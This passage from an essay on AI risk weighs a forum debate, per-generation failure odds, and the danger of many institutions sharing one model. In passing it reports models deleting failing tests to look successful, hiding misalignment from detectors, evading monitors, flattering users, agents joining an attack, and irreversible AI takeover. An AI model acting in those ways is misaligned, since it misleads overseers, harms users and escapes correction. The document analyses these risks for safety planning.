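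Participants in the forum discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagreed about how to interpret the latest models. One said that models now less often delete a failing software test to make their work appear successful, which suggests that remedies are improving. Another argued that Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment partly depend on models being unable to hide it, so the evidence from those methods weakens as models improve. A third view was that developers only need to get safely from each model to the next, so they don't need one method that works on both GPT-3 and GPT-5.4.

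That last argument makes the problem smaller without removing it. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance at each new model that the safety methods still work. Over ten models, the chance of at least one failure is about 40 percent. If the first seven models are too weak for a failure to be irreversible, developers can learn from any failure among them and repair their methods. Only a failure in the last three models could then be disastrous, and the chance of at least one is about 14 percent.

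A developer could test its foresight more directly by publishing forecasts before it runs a new model. Using only evidence from earlier models, it would predict how often the new one will lie, evade a monitor or leave its test environment, and how well each existing safeguard will work. Many accurate forecasts would give Christiano's side better evidence than it has now. If new models kept surprising their makers in small ways, there would be little reason to trust forecasts about more serious behavior. Even a perfect record would not solve Bob's problem, because no harmless test gives a model a real opportunity to take over.

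### What each failure costs

The argument that a failure leaves no second attempt applies to only some AI failures. Most are like failures in other industries. They do harm, but people can learn from them.

| Failure | Harm | What people can do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Bad release in the online shop, stopped after a ten-minute canary | About 17 failed requests | Customers try again |
| Crash of one airliner | Up to several hundred deaths | Nobody can restore the lives, but regulators can ground the type |
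| Faulty CrowdStrike file | More than eight million crashed computers | Owners repair most of them within days |
| Flattering chatbot with 500 million weekly users | About 500 people a week, if it leads one in a million into a serious mistake | The developer restores the old model but can't find everyone it harmed |
| AI takeover that people cannot reverse | Everyone | Nothing |

A failure leaves no second attempt only when it is both irreversible and large enough to destroy the people or institutions that would apply the lesson. An airliner crash is irreversible, but its damage is too limited to meet the second condition. Most of the damage from the CrowdStrike failure could be reversed, despite its enormous scale.

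Aviation mostly avoids that combination because aircraft are lost one at a time. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, but each aircraft needed its own faulty sensor reading to trigger it. Copies of an AI model also share their flaws, but they may share the trigger as well. One update, or one message that spreads between agents, could set off the same behaviour in thousands of copies at once. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Publishing a model's weights makes this worse, because the developer can't correct every copy.

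### When every copy fails together

Correlated failures tend to happen together because they have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 0.1 percent chance of a dangerous failure in any year. Together they would average one failure a year, whether or not the failures are correlated.

If the hospitals' systems fail independently, the chance that more than ten fail in the same year is about one in 100 million, and hospitals with working systems can take patients from the few that are in trouble. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same model and a single fault disables every copy, there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that they all fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a disaster involving more than ten hospitals is about 100,000 times more likely when they share a model.

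The shared fault also gives less warning. Over ten years, independent systems would produce about ten failures. The chance of seeing none is about one in 22,000, so engineers would almost certainly have something to investigate. With the shared fault, there is a 99 percent chance of no failures in the first ten years.

That clean record would be much weaker evidence than it looks. If every copy fails together, ten years without a failure count as only ten trials, however many hospitals there are. Ten clean trials show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly risk is below about 26 percent. A regulator who counted them as 10,000 separate hospital-years could wrongly conclude from the rule of three that the risk is below 0.03 percent.

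Wildavsky's own theory works only if the parts of a system don't all fail at once, because his rule of sacrifice lets some parts fail so that the whole can adapt. Short notes that Wildavsky also required backups to fail independently of the parts they back up. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky said he would rather diversify risks than unify them, and would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry.

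The same reasoning supports limiting how many hospitals, banks or power companies depend on a single AI model. These organizations could also install updates at different times and keep a way of working without AI. Buying models from different companies helps less if those companies train them in similar ways. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic caused break-ins in 2026, so a hospital using one company's model and the other's as a backup could not assume that the two would fail independently.
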